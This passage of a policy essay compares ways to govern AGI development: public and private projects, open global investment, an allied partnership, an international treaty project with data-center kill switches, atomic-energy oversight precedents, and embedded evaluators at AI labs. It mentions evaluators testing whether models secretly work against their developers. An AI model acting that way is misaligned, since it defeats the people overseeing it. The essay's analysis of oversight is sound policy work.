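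A public program could also leave private labs in business. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) oppose secret, centralized development because it would concentrate power in a few hands. They prefer an open, civilian program modeled on the Apollo moon landings, which would fund several technical approaches and help businesses and schools use AI. Government funding doesn't require secrecy or centralization.

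Whether constitutional rights, FOIA and sovereign immunity apply depends on who owns a project, however many projects there are. If Congress split one federal project into three, nobody would gain a new right against any of them, and if two private labs merged, their users would still have no First Amendment claim against the new company.

The number of projects determines whether anyone outside a project has the expertise to test its claims, and whether a researcher who resigns can do similar work elsewhere. It also affects how hard developers race, but so does ownership. A president could order two federal laboratories to slow down together, while two companies that agreed to do so might break antitrust law.

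The risk that someone seizes power depends on both the number of projects and who controls them. A single public project would put the strongest AI and the armed forces under the same president. Splitting it into several federal projects would make it harder for one director to conspire but would do little to constrain the president. Several private firms could offer more protection if enough of them refused an unlawful request. However, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which weren't clearly unlawful, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours.

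## Arrangements that would change the comparison

Most of the public projects considered so far have been secret, and most of the private labs have answered mainly to boards that their managers helped to choose. But a government can build AI in the open, and a company can let outsiders watch it work. Several writers have proposed arrangements that would change who knows what an AI developer is doing and who can act on that knowledge.

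| Design | Who holds the information | Who can question | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open civilian project | Anyone, apart from what the law keeps secret | Legislators, courts and outside researchers | Legislators through the budget, courts and voters |
| Passive public shareholding | The company and its regulators | Regulators, while the public fund can ask only what other shareholders can | Regulators and courts |
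| Open global investment | The company, its investors and the host government | Shareholders and governments in many countries | The host government and whoever has most of the votes |
| Allied partnership | The companies and the US government, which share some of it with allies | Allied governments and legislatures | The US government, or allies by withdrawing |
| International project | Contractors and member governments | Member governments | Member governments, by vote or by switching off the computers |

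### An open civilian project

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, use "public AI" to mean publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They argue that governments learn to regulate AI partly by building it. They also think citizens could influence a public model through hearings or votes, which citizens have no right to demand from a company.

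In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights, code and training methods, and enough documentation for others to reconstruct the training data. An outside researcher can check their claims without a FOIA request, a lawsuit or a whistleblower. The Swiss parliament can also cut the universities' budgets.

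Apertus is far from the frontier, though. Training the larger version took roughly a fifteenth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 begins to cover a developer. If a more capable model with published weights turned out to help people make biological weapons, parliament could punish its developers but couldn't undo the release. Vincent and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with safety, and mention that developers could publish summary statistics without the weights. An AGI project could similarly publish its budget, safety rules and most test results.

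Openness in one agency doesn't guarantee openness in another. The 1958 law that created NASA requires the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its work. While NASA was broadcasting moon landings live, the National Reconnaissance Office was operating spy satellites, and the government didn't admit the office existed until 1992. If Congress created an open AGI laboratory alongside a secret military one, voters might see only the less dangerous part of the work.

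### A public stake without votes

Sanders wants public shares to carry votes, but Kalash wants them to be passive. Independent trustees with a narrow financial mandate would fill any board seats the fund had. General laws would set the rules on safety, liability and what a model may say, and the government would have no special power over the model's answers.

Shares of this kind add almost no accountability, and their main advantage is that they interfere less with the regulators. Kalash also wants governments to negotiate other terms when they help AI companies with money or computing. These include access rights and an escrow arrangement, in which a third party would hold copies of safety documents. Escrow could do more for accountability than the shares, because investigators could still get the documents if the company collapsed.

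Some conflict of interest would remain, because a president who wanted to protect the fund could pressure the regulator, whichever office managed the shares.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies develop AGI under a host government's regulation, while people and governments everywhere buy their shares. Some shares might carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company. To make the promise credible, the company could put data centers abroad, or give a group of countries cryptographic keys that would let two-thirds of the group halt its computers.

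Bostrom points out that a US government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares such a project with worldwide stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. The US project scores about 0.96 even if every American has equal influence over it. He estimates that stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

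But that estimate describes who owns shares, and votes could be much more concentrated. Bostrom suggests that the shares with 1,000 votes could go to founders. Anthropic's listing is already close to his model, and its co-founders kept half the votes on most matters. A Gini coefficient also doesn't measure whether anyone can make the managers explain themselves.

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that it would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Another worried that the builders of a superintelligence could make it favor them over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that governments could tax extreme gains heavily, and that officials and charity executives misuse their positions too. That is true, but it doesn't explain how a shareholder on another continent would discover such misuse.

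The promise not to nationalize also has a drawback. The host government could still regulate the company or stop it from developing more advanced models, but it would give up the option of taking over a dominant firm that had become dangerous. The promise that protects foreign investors from Washington would also protect the company's managers.

### A partnership between allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a project that the United States would lead with its allies and the main Western AI companies. He compares it to the program that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allied countries shared the cost with the United States and Lockheed Martin built the aircraft. He ranks his proposed project above a private or national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but second for security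 and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

Several parliaments would debate the cost, so the project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project. But Belfield expects Washington to consult its partners and then make the final decisions. The partners' main sanction would be to leave, taking their chips and chipmaking equipment with them. This threat could be serious while the project was still building data centers, but weaker once it had enough chips.

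The leading country in a joint program can also punish a partner. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air-defense system.

Promises to allies are fragile if legislators don't know about them. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. Most of Congress had never heard of the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

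### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher William MacAskill would put the partners' rights in a treaty. His draft, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built a global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's permission for any other very large training run.

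The United States would own 52 percent of the project, the other founders would share 15 percent, and all countries in good standing would share 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what rules to set for the AI's values, would need two-thirds of the votes. Those rules are supposed to prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person.

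This protection could fail because companies' shares wouldn't carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, which would prevent this, but his draft treaty omits that rule.

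The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, so a worried government could stop the project without winning a vote or a lawsuit. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse, and suggests a weaker version in which each founding country could destroy only its own share of the chips.

All these powers belong to governments. The draft treaty doesn't provide for a court, an inspector or public access to records, so citizens would depend on their own leaders to tell them about a failed test. MacAskill tentatively thinks this is the best feasible design, but he is more hesitant than when he first wrote it. One of his main worries is that the design could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

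### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the strongest system Congress has had for overseeing a secret technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members didn't have to guess what to ask about.

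The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wrote legislation for both chambers and handled nearly every bill on atomic energy, whereas most joint committees can only study a subject. From 1963, the Atomic Energy Commission needed yearly authorization from Congress for its whole budget, which gave the committee regular control over the commission's plans. Some agreements with foreign governments also had to wait while the committee reviewed them.

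In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. They found American nuclear weapons already loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry to prevent unauthorized use. They warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, who in 1962 ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Voters couldn't have found this problem, and a committee that received only brief annual reports might have missed it too. In 1957 the Joint Committee also held public hearings on fallout, which gave Americans a source of information besides the AEC.

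However, the committee also advocated for the program. It pressed Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb, demanded more weapons production and promoted nuclear submarines and power plants. It often complained that the AEC was moving too slowly. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued that the committee had come to share the executive's job of making atomic policy. If so, it had less reason to look for faults in that policy.

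Several influential members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came from states with major atomic installations, including Clinton Anderson of New Mexico and Henry Jackson of Washington. Other legislators couldn't easily challenge them because they lacked the same secret information. The committee promoted atomic energy while overseeing it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

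Congress could give an AGI committee the same right to information without the same monopoly. It could rotate the committee's members, give a second committee responsibility for safety, and let GAO's technical staff work for both. More overseers would increase the risk of leaks. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's own staff had prepared, leaving it on a train. Handling documents carefully would reduce that risk without keeping most of Congress ignorant.

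### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this access. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development.

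Anthropic has gone further so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize in public.

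Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs permission to publish. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could lose business if it publishes a harsh report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it.

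OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
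- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage an engineer who knows of a hidden test result from coming forward, and that engineer may be the person the evaluators most need to meet. OpenAI replied that no standards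 exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, since very few employees work under such restrictions.

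In Bovens's terms, the evaluators can get information and ask questions, but they can't impose a penalty beyond bad publicity. Their reports could still help a regulator, court or shareholder that can impose one. Each lab chooses its evaluators and no law requires it to renew their agreements, so it could drop an evaluator that criticized it.

### The choices that matter most

How much a project keeps secret affects every other check on it. A project has good reasons to hide its weights, its security arrangements and the details of attacks its models can carry out. It has much weaker reasons to hide a failed safety test from legislators with clearances, or to hide from the public that an accident occurred and whom it harmed. Congress could write these distinctions into the law creating the project, so that the director couldn't decide case by case what to hide.

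Overseers also need protection from the people they oversee. After *Slaughter*, Congress can protect them most reliably by putting them outside the executive branch, as it did with GAO. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove can't exercise executive power. GAO could therefore investigate an AGI project but couldn't order it to stop. Congress could partly solve this by funding the project in stages and requiring a new vote before each training run that is much larger than the last. If GAO's findings dissatisfied Congress, it could stop the next run by not approving the money.

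Private evaluators need a similar guarantee. A law could require labs to admit evaluators who are chosen by a public body and paid from a fee on the whole industry. Then a lab that disliked a report couldn't end the evaluators' access or funding.

Separating the operator from the regulator is easier when the operator is private. If the president runs the project and can dismiss its regulator, putting the project and the regulator in different agencies achieves little. Congress would have to give some power over the project to people the president can't dismiss, such as state officials, who can already fine federal plants over hazardous waste.
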